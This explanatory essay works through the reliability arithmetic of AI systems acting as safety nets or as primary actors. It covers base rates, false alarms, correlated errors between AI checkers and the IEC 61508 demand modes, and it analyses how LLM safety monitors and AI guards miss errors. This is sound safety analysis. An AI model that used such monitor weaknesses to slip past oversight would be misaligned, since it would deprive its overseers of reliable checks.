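# How reliability demands change when AI moves from safety net to primary actor

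## The two roles and how their errors are counted

Developers usually describe the reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. How low that rate has to be depends on what follows from an error, which in turn depends on the system's role. The system is a *safety net* if it backs up a person or another machine and acts only when that decision-maker seems to have failed. It is the *primary actor* if its own output takes effect, whether or not anything checks it. Safety engineers have worked with such distinctions for decades, and one standard for industrial protection systems has two reliability scales. But a small change in the software around an AI model can move it from one role to the other.

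A spelling checker is a safety net. If a writer misspells five words on a 400-word page and the checker underlines four of them, it has missed 20% of the mistakes, but the page is still much better for it. Dictation software is a primary actor because it produces the text itself. An error rate of 20% would put 80 wrong words on the same page, too many for people to keep using the software. The checker's 20% is a share of the writer's mistakes, while the dictation software's is a share of all the words on the page.

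### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A safety net can go wrong in two ways. Its *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags or blocks. Neither rate depends on the *base rate*, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, diseased or otherwise in need of intervention.

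Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm, called the *operating point*. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) analyzes this choice for a monitor that follows the output of a large language model (LLM) step by step and raises an alarm as soon as a safety score drops below the threshold. A higher threshold makes the monitor quicker to flag, so false alarms go up as misses go down. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a miss rate alone, since a safety net that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. In mammography, the same product can run at opposite operating points in different roles.

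The false-alarm rate also depends on whether errors are counted per step or per sequence. Under that monitor's definition, a harmless sequence counts as a false alarm if any step in it triggers an alarm. If a safety net has a 0.5% false-alarm rate per step, and alarms are independent across steps, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 100-step tasks.

### A million actions

In this example, a human administrator runs 1,000,000 commands on a company's servers, 1,000 of which are dangerous. Each dangerous command is a *demand*, an occasion on which the primary actor has failed and the safety net is needed. An AI system checks every command before it runs. It misses 20% of the dangerous commands (its miss rate) and flags 0.5% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

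| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Let through | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The safety net stops 800 dangerous commands and lets through 200, which are the *residual harm*. It also stops 4,995 harmless commands, so only about 14% of the commands it stops are dangerous.

If an AI system takes the administrator's place with nothing behind it, it can go wrong on only 0.02% of commands to leave the same 200 harmful ones in a million. The permitted error rate has dropped from 20% to 0.02%, a factor of 1,000, which is the inverse of the base rate. In general, with base rate *b* and miss rate *m*, a safety net leaves harm in a share *b* × *m* of all actions, while a lone primary actor with error rate *e* leaves harm in a share *e*. Setting the two equal gives *m*/*e* = 1/*b*. The net can miss 20% of harmful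 commands and still match the lone actor's result because the administrator already gets 999 commands in 1,000 right.

Whether an error rate counts as progress depends on the *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the AI system. A system that errs on 0.05% of commands would cause 500 harmful ones, half as many as the 1,000 the administrator causes alone. But the company in the example already has both the administrator and the net, who together leave 200, so the replacement would result in two and a half times as many harmful commands as it has now.

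If a primary actor has a safety net that stops 80% of its dangerous commands, its allowable error rate returns to 0.1%. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that the evidence an AI system needs depends directly on how the larger system uses it. If a conventional, independent safety function can shut the process down, a mistake by the AI controller trips that function and interrupts production. The mistake is then a reliability problem, and the burden of proof for safety stays with the simpler device. This argument holds only if the safety function is independent of the AI system and the process changes slowly enough for an intervention to arrive before the state is unsafe. A command that deletes a database takes effect at once, so the safety net has to check it before it runs.

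The error rates that AI developers publish are also hard to judge without knowing the AI's role. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while tests of language models show jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) succeeding in tens of percent of attempts. They decline to call these rates unacceptable, though they seem very far from acceptable, because acceptability depends on the context of use, which the tests mostly leave out.

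### Why most alarms are wrong

The 14% in the example surprises people who have just read that the net's false-alarm rate is half a percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms are right when its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are right when the rate is 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected that at the higher rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

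Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector far more than the detection rate does. Likewise, in the example of the million commands, halving the safety net's miss rate to 10% raises the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 15%, while halving the false-alarm rate instead raises it to 24%.

AI monitors have the same problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined monitors that watch AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of their alarms concerned harmless runs. Those shares depend on how many dangerous runs the test data held, and they would be higher if dangerous runs were rarer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict, from the innocent-looking early steps of a task, that the task will end in an unethical act. It then recalculates the results for a base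 rate of 8%, a figure taken from the share of malicious requests among real user queries. At that rate, a detector that is right on 90% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the harmless ones is right in only 44% of its flags.

In that comparison of seven model configurations, GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the bad cases and raised no false alarms, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but just 35% of its flags were correct. *PreAct-Bench* required a miss rate of at most 25% and at least 70% correct flags, and none of the seven passed. It calls flags like Gemma's largely uninformative, which seems too harsh, because a flag that raises the chance of trouble from 8% to 35% carries a good deal of information. Whether such a flag is worth having depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and a fixed pass mark doesn't reflect that.

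### When a safety net is worth having

A net is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false alarms. Write *H* for the cost of one dangerous action that goes through, *C* for the cost of one false alarm and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The condition, leaving aside the cost of running the net, is

*b* × (1 − *m*) × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *C*.

For the million commands, this means 800 × *H* > 4,995 × *C*, so the net is worth using if one dangerous command does more than about 6.2 times as much harm as one false alarm. That is clearly the case if a false alarm takes two minutes of an administrator's time and a dangerous command can wipe a customer database, but it is debatable if a false alarm locks a hospital out of its records for a night. Gemma raises a little under two false flags for each correct one, so its flags would be worth using if a dangerous command does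 more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

One of three things that can change this calculation is a better primary actor, which can make a safety net lose its value even if the net works as well as before. If the administrator's dangerous commands fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the same net stops 8 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Each harm prevented must now be at least 625 times as bad as a false alarm for the net to be worth using.

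The choice of threshold also affects whether the false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a more sensitive threshold lowers the miss rate to 10% and raises the false-alarm rate to 2%. The net now stops 900 dangerous commands and raises 19,980 false alarms, an average of 22 per catch, which still looks tolerable. But the 100 additional catches bring 14,985 more false alarms, about 150 each. That can be a reason to reject this setting even if the average justifies having a net.

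Someone also has to act on the alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that when the base rate is low, a company that responds to every signal pays heavily for the false ones, while a company that ignores the signals has a useless detector. If the administrator, tired of being wrongly stopped, overrides half of the correct alarms, the safety net stops 400 dangerous commands and its effective miss rate is 60%, compared with the 20% in its test report.

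### The miss rate that counts

The cases that reach a safety net are those the primary actor got wrong, and they tend to be the hard ones. So far the example has assumed that the net misses 20% of the administrator's dangerous commands because it misses 20% of dangerous commands in general, but that inference is usually wrong.

Suppose the net's developers tested it on a collection in which 80% of the dangerous commands were obvious and 20% were subtle. It missed 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, for an average miss rate of 20%. But a competent administrator rarely types an obviously dangerous command, so suppose that 200 of the 1,000 demands are obvious and 800 are subtle. The net then misses 10 obvious ones and 640 subtle ones, or 650 in all. Its *conditional miss rate*, the miss rate on only the cases that the primary actor got wrong, is 65%. The residual harm is more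 than three times what it would be at the average miss rate, and a harm has to be at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 6.2 times, for the net to be worth using.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a general formula for the chance that two systems both fail on a case. It is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both and zero when their failures are independent. A negative covariance is better still, because the second system then does best where the first is weak. In their example, software marks suspicious spots on X-ray films for a human reader. The figures are invented but realistic, with nine easy cases for every difficult one. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers the combined miss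 rate from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, although a developer trying to lower the software's average miss rate would probably have started with the easy ones.

When one AI system checks another, their errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

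Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate *p* and an error correlation *ρ*, the chance that one errs where the other has is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 8% and *ρ* at 0.56, that chance is about 60%, so a checker that is right 92% of the time would catch only about 40% of the other's errors.

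McDermid and colleagues had warned that an AI system guarding another is prone to such common failures unless the guard is a different model with different training data. Using a guard from another company does not seem to be enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from the same one, but only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Although the small models were right only about 66% of the time, the same kind of arithmetic suggests that one of them would miss roughly 45% of a frontier model's errors, fewer than another frontier model would. It would also raise false alarms on about a third of the cases that the frontier model got right, against 3 or 4% for a frontier checker. These figures are for judgements of answer quality, and those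 for dangerous actions may differ.

### What testing can show

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*, which the statistician James Hanley published in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

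The rule gives results close to the exact figures. To show 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, it requires 3,000 tests without a failure, while the exact number is 2,995, according to a worked example in the documentation of *reliability*, a software library for engineers.

Under the rule, the lone primary actor in the running example must carry out 15,000 commands without a harmful error to show that it meets its limit of 0.02%. If it makes one harmful error, the number rises to about 23,700. The safety net can show a miss rate below 20% by catching 15 dangerous commands out of 15. A net that really misses one in five would rarely pass that test, so its developers would count misses instead. For example, 40 misses in 200 dangerous cases would put the rate between about 15% and 26%. Either way, the net needs tens or hundreds of cases, while the primary actor needs many thousands.

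The safety net needs fewer test commands than the primary actor only if its developers assemble dangerous cases on purpose. In live traffic, dangerous commands turn up once in a thousand, so collecting 15 of them takes about 15,000 commands, as many as the primary actor needs. But assembling cases brings back the selection problem, because invented cases yield an average miss rate, and measuring the conditional rate requires real mistakes by the real primary actor. Strigini and colleagues add that trials of X-ray software have to use a much higher proportion of cancers than the under 1% in a screened population, and that this may itself change how the readers behave.

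The failure rates of a primary actor and its safety net can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Suppose 300 trials without a failure show that the primary actor fails less than 1% of the time, and 300 more show the same for the net. If their failures were independent, the pair would fail less than once in 10,000 trials, a rate that would take 30,000 trials to show directly. But if the net misses 60% of the primary actor's failures, the pair could fail 60 times in 10,000. The trials must also be independent of each other, because a thousand commands from one session on one server provide much less evidence than a thousand from different sessions on different servers.

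### When the roles change hands

When an AI system takes over the action, the person who used to act often stays on to watch it, so the two swap roles. The administrator's rate of one dangerous command in 1,000 describes their errors in issuing commands, so we can't use it to estimate how many of a machine's dangerous commands the same person would notice.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to such people in process plants. Manual skill fades without practice, so an operator who once ran the process well may be a beginner again when they have to take over. Conditions are also likely to be abnormal then, which calls for more skill than usual. An operator in charge keeps track of the plant's state, but one who takes over in a hurry must make decisions without that knowledge. People are also bad at watching for rare faults for long periods. And the company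 installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, who must now judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Dekker (2025), in *The ironies of human factors*, still lists that irony more than forty years later.

Overseeing a machine gets harder as the machine improves, because its errors become rarer. If an AI system errs on 0.02% of commands, its overseer sees one dangerous command in 5,000. Someone who reviews 100 commands a day would see one about every 50 working days. For this reason, Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in operator training.

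A safety net can also change how the primary actor behaves. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers of X-rays might unconsciously become less attentive as their software improved, though they doubted that readers would see enough of its rare misses to notice an improvement. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) mention the operator who fails to react because the computer raised no alarm, and caution that the usual term, "over-reliance", may rest on a misunderstanding. The running example gives some support for their caution. A command that the net has passed is dangerous about once in 5,000 times, compared with once in 1,000 before the check, so it is fairly sensible to look at it less closely.

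It adds demands on the net, whether or not it is sensible. With a miss rate of 20%, the net stops being a benefit once the administrator issues five times as many dangerous commands as before, because 20% of 5,000 is the original 1,000. That much carelessness is hard to imagine, but at the conditional miss rate of 65%, an increase of 54% is enough. Sagan (2004) discussed such effects for guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra forces may lead each guard to leave the work to others, or lead the organisation to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

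There is experimental evidence for the shirking, at least among people who share a monitoring task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants watched an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those with a partner cross-checked less and found 25% fewer of the system's failures, and even the combined results of a pair were no better than those of one person working alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the effect went away and pairs did better than individuals. For the administrator, such feedback would have to include the dangerous commands that the net stopped, because a company that counts only the harm that gets past the net cannot tell a careful administrator from a careless one with a good net.

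## Industrial protection systems: one standard with two reliability scales

Chemical plants and railways had safety nets and primary actors long before AI, and safety engineers measure the reliability of the two in different units. The units come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It covers *safety functions*, single tasks such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

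The right unit depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the three modes in the 2010 edition. A function is in *low demand mode* if it acts only on demand, no more than once a year, and in *high demand mode* if demands come more often. A function in *continuous mode* keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

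A chemical plant's protection system is a safety net because it doesn't affect the plant until the plant or its control system fails. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces the IEC's explanation, contrasts it with a furnace's burner control and an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls. These run all the time, and a dangerous failure in one leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. Anti-lock brakes, like the protection system, act only on demand, but a driver on icy roads may need them many times a year, which would put them in high demand mode.

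The standard has four *safety integrity levels*, with level 4 the strictest. Each level has one range for low demand mode and another for the other two modes. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failures, gives both sets of ranges.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand and continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
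|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A protection function that fails on one demand in 11 still qualifies for level 1, while a continuous function at the same level may fail dangerously only about once in 11 years. The lowest failure rate anyone may claim, at the upper limit of level 4, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands for a protection function or one in a billion hours for a continuous function.

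Lundteigen and Rausand explain why the units differ in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. A function that rarely has to act can stay broken for months without harming anyone. Engineers therefore care about whether it is broken when a demand arrives, and they run regular *proof tests* to find hidden breakdowns before then. If a function acts all the time, any dangerous failure may cause an accident directly, so engineers care about how often it fails.

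### One hazard worked both ways

For a low-demand function, the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the function fails on a demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* writes this as *h* = *d* × PFD, where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand. This is the same product as *b* × *m* in the example of the million commands, but with yearly rates instead of shares of all actions. If *h* is the tolerable accident rate, the protection system's required PFD is *h*/*d*. The formula holds only if the protection system is independent enough of the process and its controls that one fault does not disable both.

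Suppose a pressure vessel must not burst more than once in 20,000 years, and its control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once in 10 years. The protection system can then fail on at most (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.0005 of demands, or one in 2,000, which is level 3.

Without a protection system, the controller has to prevent the burst by itself. Every dangerous failure of the controller is now an accident, so its permitted failure rate is the tolerable accident rate, once in 20,000 years. At 8,760 hours a year, that is about 5.7 failures in a billion hours, or level 4. This level can't be compared directly with the earlier level 3, which applied to the protection system and is on a different scale. The controller used to fail once in 10 years, so it now has to become 2,000 times more reliable.

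Evidence for the lone controller is also much harder to collect. By the rule of three, 6,000 demands without a failure would show that the protection system meets its limit, while the controller would have to run for 60,000 years without one. A test rig that simulates one pressure rise a minute gets through 6,000 demands in 100 hours. Real demands occur once every 10 years, so testing the protection system on those alone would also take 60,000 years.

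The rig therefore has to be realistic. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) consider random testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, provided that each kind of demand occurs as often in the tests as in real operation and that the testers can reliably tell a correct response from a wrong one. There is no such shortcut for testing the controller, which would take 60 years even with 1,000 identical plants running at once.

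### The dispute over once a year

Several specialists think the boundary between low and high demand is in the wrong place. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the one-year threshold "technically wrong" because the boundary should depend on how often the system is tested.

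Under the 1998 edition of the standard, a function also counted as high demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests, according to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*. The rule made sense because a test helps only if it finds a breakdown before the next demand. Monthly tests help a lot if a function is needed every six months, but testing every 20 years does almost nothing for a function needed every year. The 2010 edition dropped this criterion and kept only the threshold of one demand per year.

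Oddly, this means a device can get a worse rating for an easier job. An engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, works through the example of a device that has hidden dangerous breakdowns at a rate of just under one per 10 million hours and is never tested during its 20-year life. With slightly more than one demand a year, the per-hour scale applies and the device reaches level 3. With slightly less than one, it is rated on its average probability of failure on demand, which is about 0.009, and reaches only level 2.

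The mistake is applying the low-demand formula here. The formula assumes that demands are at least ten times rarer than tests, which for this device means at most one demand in 200 years. At one demand a year, it predicts an accident about every 110 years, although the device breaks down only about once in 1,140 years. If someone repairs the device after the first accident, each breakdown can cause at most one accident, so the accident rate rises towards the breakdown rate as demands become more frequent, but never exceeds it.

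The critics seem right that a calendar year has no special meaning. Hokstad proposes one formula for both low and high demand, which counts each real demand as a test, and would keep the per-hour measure mainly for continuous functions.

The choice of scale matters when a rarely used function starts to be needed often. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a flare system, which burns off gas from a plant. If pressure builds up in a collecting drum, an electronic function has to open a valve. If that fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. When demands rise from two a year to 20, the share on which the electronic function is allowed to fail drops from 0.5% (level 2) to 0.05% (level 3), although neither the function nor the tolerable accident rate has changed.

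To meet the stricter limit with the same parts, the operators would have to test the function about 36 times a year, up from about four. If the tolerable accident rate were also ten times lower, they would need 359 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such schedules unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment. They recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands.

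On the per-hour scale, the requirement stays the same however often demands come. The figures imply that the mechanical device fails on 1% of demands, so the electronic function is allowed at most about 1.1 dangerous failures in a million hours, which is only level 1. Its parts break down about four times in a million hours, which is also level 1 but nearly four times too often. With 36 tests a year, the same parts would reach level 3 on the other scale and meet the requirement there, so a level means little without its scale.

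If demands on the pressure vessel's protection system rose from one in 10 years to 10 a year, the permitted failure probability would fall from 0.0005 to 0.000005, half the smallest value the standard allows anyone to claim. The system would still act only on demand, but it would need the reliability of a primary actor.

### Two channels, one of them very simple

A common way to increase reliability is to add a second protection system. Littlewood and Rushby's argument began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its required probability of failure on demand was 1 in 1,000 or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

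If both systems failed on 1 in 1,000 demands, they would fail together on one in a million only if their failures were independent. But the same demands tend to be hard for both, so assessors would have to add the covariance term from the X-ray example, which they typically don't know and can't easily estimate. In the worst case, the second system fails on exactly the demands that the software gets wrong, and the two together still fail on 1 in 1,000.

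Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by starting from the designers' claim that the simple system is *perfect*, meaning that it has no design faults and so will never fail because of one. The designers may be wrong, so the system is only "possibly perfect", and assessors assign a probability *p*ᴮ to its being imperfect. The argument then makes the most pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect system fails every time the software does. Both systems fail on a demand only if the simple system is imperfect and the software fails on that demand, which it does with probability *p*ᴬ.

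These two events are independent because whether the system is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, even when a hard demand makes the software fail. The probability that both fail is therefore at most *p*ᴬ × *p*ᴮ. A 1% chance of being imperfect is more useful than a 1% failure rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate could have all its failures on demands where the software also fails.

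If the software fails in testing, however, assessors may wonder whether the developers of both systems misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, *C*, for such shared faults and assume that both systems are certain to fail if there is one. With *C* at 0.00001, *p*ᴬ at 0.001 and *p*ᴮ at 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Showing this directly would take about 150,000 failure-free demands, whereas the argument needs about 3,000 for the software, along with formal proofs and other analysis for the simple system.

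Those savings depend on expert judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in estimating the probability of imperfection, and a single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection. The term for shared faults also limits how far better systems can lower the bound. If *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would stay near one in 100,000.

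A second system also brings more false alarms, because either one can shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong. Sometimes this only costs money, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out that when a railway's signalling system trips without cause, staff have to direct trains by hand for a while and may send two into the same section of track. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have prevented the reset.

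Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. It made the safety net depend on the primary actor's own report of its health, and one fuel computer was still giving correct commands, although they never reached the pumps.

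Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to a primary actor that runs continuously with a simple monitor behind it. Excluding accidents caused by faults in shared parts such as sensors, the accident rate is at most the primary actor's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. For the pressure vessel, a controller that fails once in 10 years would be good enough if assessors put the chance of an imperfect monitor at 1 in 2,000. Under aircraft guidelines, which apply similar reasoning, a system at level A, the most demanding level of assurance, can combine an operating channel developed to the lower level C with a monitor developed to level A. The monitor has to meet the stricter standard because the case for the whole system depends on it.

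### What carries over to learned systems

IEC 61508 classes all software failures as *systematic*. If a program fails on an input, it fails on that input every time, unlike a valve that wears out. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that probabilities still apply to software, because the inputs arrive more or less at random and so the failures do too. The same holds for a learned system such as a classifier, and the rule of three works for it as long as the test inputs resemble those in operation.

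But then the result depends on the inputs as much as on the system. A classifier that missed 1 in 2,000 of last year's demands may miss 1 in 20 of this year's, with no change to its code, because users have started doing something new. When developers do change the software, the chapter treats the changed version as a new item. On that view, a protection system that has passed its 6,000 demands has to start again after retraining.

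The standard's measure for low demand, average probability of failure on demand, is a poor fit for learned safety nets. It is formally an *unavailability*, the average share of time in which the function cannot act, so a classifier that is always running but sometimes wrong would have an unavailability of zero. Assessors of a learned safety net need its conditional miss rate, the share of real demands it misses.

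As demands become more frequent, the accident rate of the untested device levels off, because its failures are breakdowns, which happen at the same rate however often the device is needed. The standard's definitions also recognise failures that the demands themselves cause, whose number depends only on how many demands there are. A classifier's misses are of this kind, so its accident rate keeps rising as demands become more frequent. If a classifier with a miss rate of 0.0005 gets 10 demands a year instead of one in 10 years, it lets through one accident in 200 years instead of one in 20,000.

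Most learned systems cannot support a claim of perfection. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that engineers verify critical software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They propose putting a "guard" around the weakly assured component, a separate device, backed by strong evidence, that checks the component's behaviour during operation. The AI safety frameworks they examined relied mostly on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

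The two-channel argument therefore works well for an AI controller with a simple pressure switch behind it. It doesn't work for two AI models that check each other, because a claim of perfection isn't plausible for either one, and the calculation must again include the covariance of their errors. Many tasks for AI also have no equivalent of a pressure limit. A simple program can block every command that deletes a database, but it can't determine whether the administrator wanted a particular one deleted. Blocking them all will produce false alarms, and if the developers replace the program with a model that judges intent, they lose the simplicity that made the claim of perfection plausible.

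The standard is changing to account for AI. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed in November 2026. BSI's draft text of the same title sorts algorithms into three technology classes, roughly by how far existing safety methods can cover them. The draft applies on its own to class I, but applies to class II only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it offers integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the algorithm.

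## Laboratory hazard checks: whether 70% accuracy is unsafe or useful

Both sides of a recent dispute about AI in research laboratories accept that the models miss about 30% of hazards, but they disagree about whether that makes the models unsafe. A standard with two reliability scales might have settled much of this dispute.

The 70% figure comes from LabSafety Bench, a set of test questions that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory situations, which yield 3,128 open-ended questions. Some of these ask a model to name the hazards, and others ask what an unsafe action would lead to. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models. Several did well on the multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the open-ended ones.

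According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy, particularly for designing experiments and running them autonomously. They cited the 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs, where people had overlooked a build-up of static energy, as the kind of accident that flawed advice from a model could make worse. They also worried that researchers trust the models too much, because over 30% of those surveyed had moderate to high trust in the models' suggestions.

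Gaulin soon extended the warning to a more modest use of AI, writing in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making*, an article for the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, that the results raise concerns about models' ability to support experimental decisions. When a model only supports a decision, a person remains in charge of it, and 70% accuracy may be good enough.

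### What newer models score

The 19 models are now old, and newer ones have mostly been tested on other benchmarks. In *SafeSceneReason* (2026), which covers industrial scenes, the best of eight recent models answered 89% of 84 hazard-identification questions correctly. This suggests progress, but the questions were multiple-choice, which is easier than noticing a hazard unprompted. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested about 30 models on laboratory tasks filmed by a robot. Scores were on average 32% lower when the models had to find the hazards and plan a safe response themselves than when they chose among given answers.

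A score is also hard to interpret without a human score on the same questions. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave models photographs, spectra and other records from real experiments and asked what was going on or what to do next. On 100 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, while five PhD-level researchers averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, so both human groups would have fallen well short of a 70% pass mark.

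### Radpour's arithmetic

Radpour objects that Zhou and colleagues judged the models as if nobody else were looking for hazards. Laboratory staff already look for hazards, but they get tired, overlook things outside their immediate task and grow used to small departures from procedure. If a model checks their work, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it. Radpour calculates how often that would happen in three cases.

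| | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Ordinary researcher, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Tired researcher on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It is a projection, since nobody ran an experiment, and the figures for people are assumptions. Those assumptions are reasonable, though. Sun and colleagues report that, in the robot's footage, people found 85% of the unsafe factors that annotators had listed and GPT-5.2 found 70%.

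The table also shows that the AI's accuracy matters much less when it is a safety net than when it is the primary actor. Improving the AI from 60% to 70% lowers the share of unnoticed hazards by two percentage points if a researcher is also checking, and by ten if the AI works alone. Without the researcher, the AI would have to find 94% of hazards to match the 6% that go unnoticed when both check.

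The tired researcher gains the most from the AI, 35 percentage points, but would gain 30 of those points by going home and doing the work in the morning instead.

### When both miss the same hazards

Radpour's multiplication assumes independent errors. Suppose the AI misses 60% of the hazards that the researcher has missed, instead of 30%. For 1,000 hazards, the two assumptions give these results:

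| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both notice the hazard | 560 | 620 |
| Only the researcher notices | 240 | 180 |
| Only the AI notices | 140 | 80 |
| Neither notices | 60 | 120 |

The researcher still finds 800 hazards and the AI 700, but together they now miss 12%, twice the share in Radpour's table. The AI is still useful, since the researcher alone would miss 20%. With the same two scores, the share missed by both could range from zero, if the AI caught everything the researcher missed, to 20%, if it caught none of it.

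Radpour expects the errors to be largely uncorrelated because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. This is a good argument for lapses of attention, but a weaker one for hazards that the researcher doesn't know about or that the written plan leaves out. If the plan doesn't mention that a metal drum is not earthed, a model that reads only the plan is no more likely to notice than the plan's author was. If half of the researcher's misses are lapses and half are unknown or omitted hazards, and the AI misses the usual 30% of the lapses but 90% of the others, it misses 60% of them overall.

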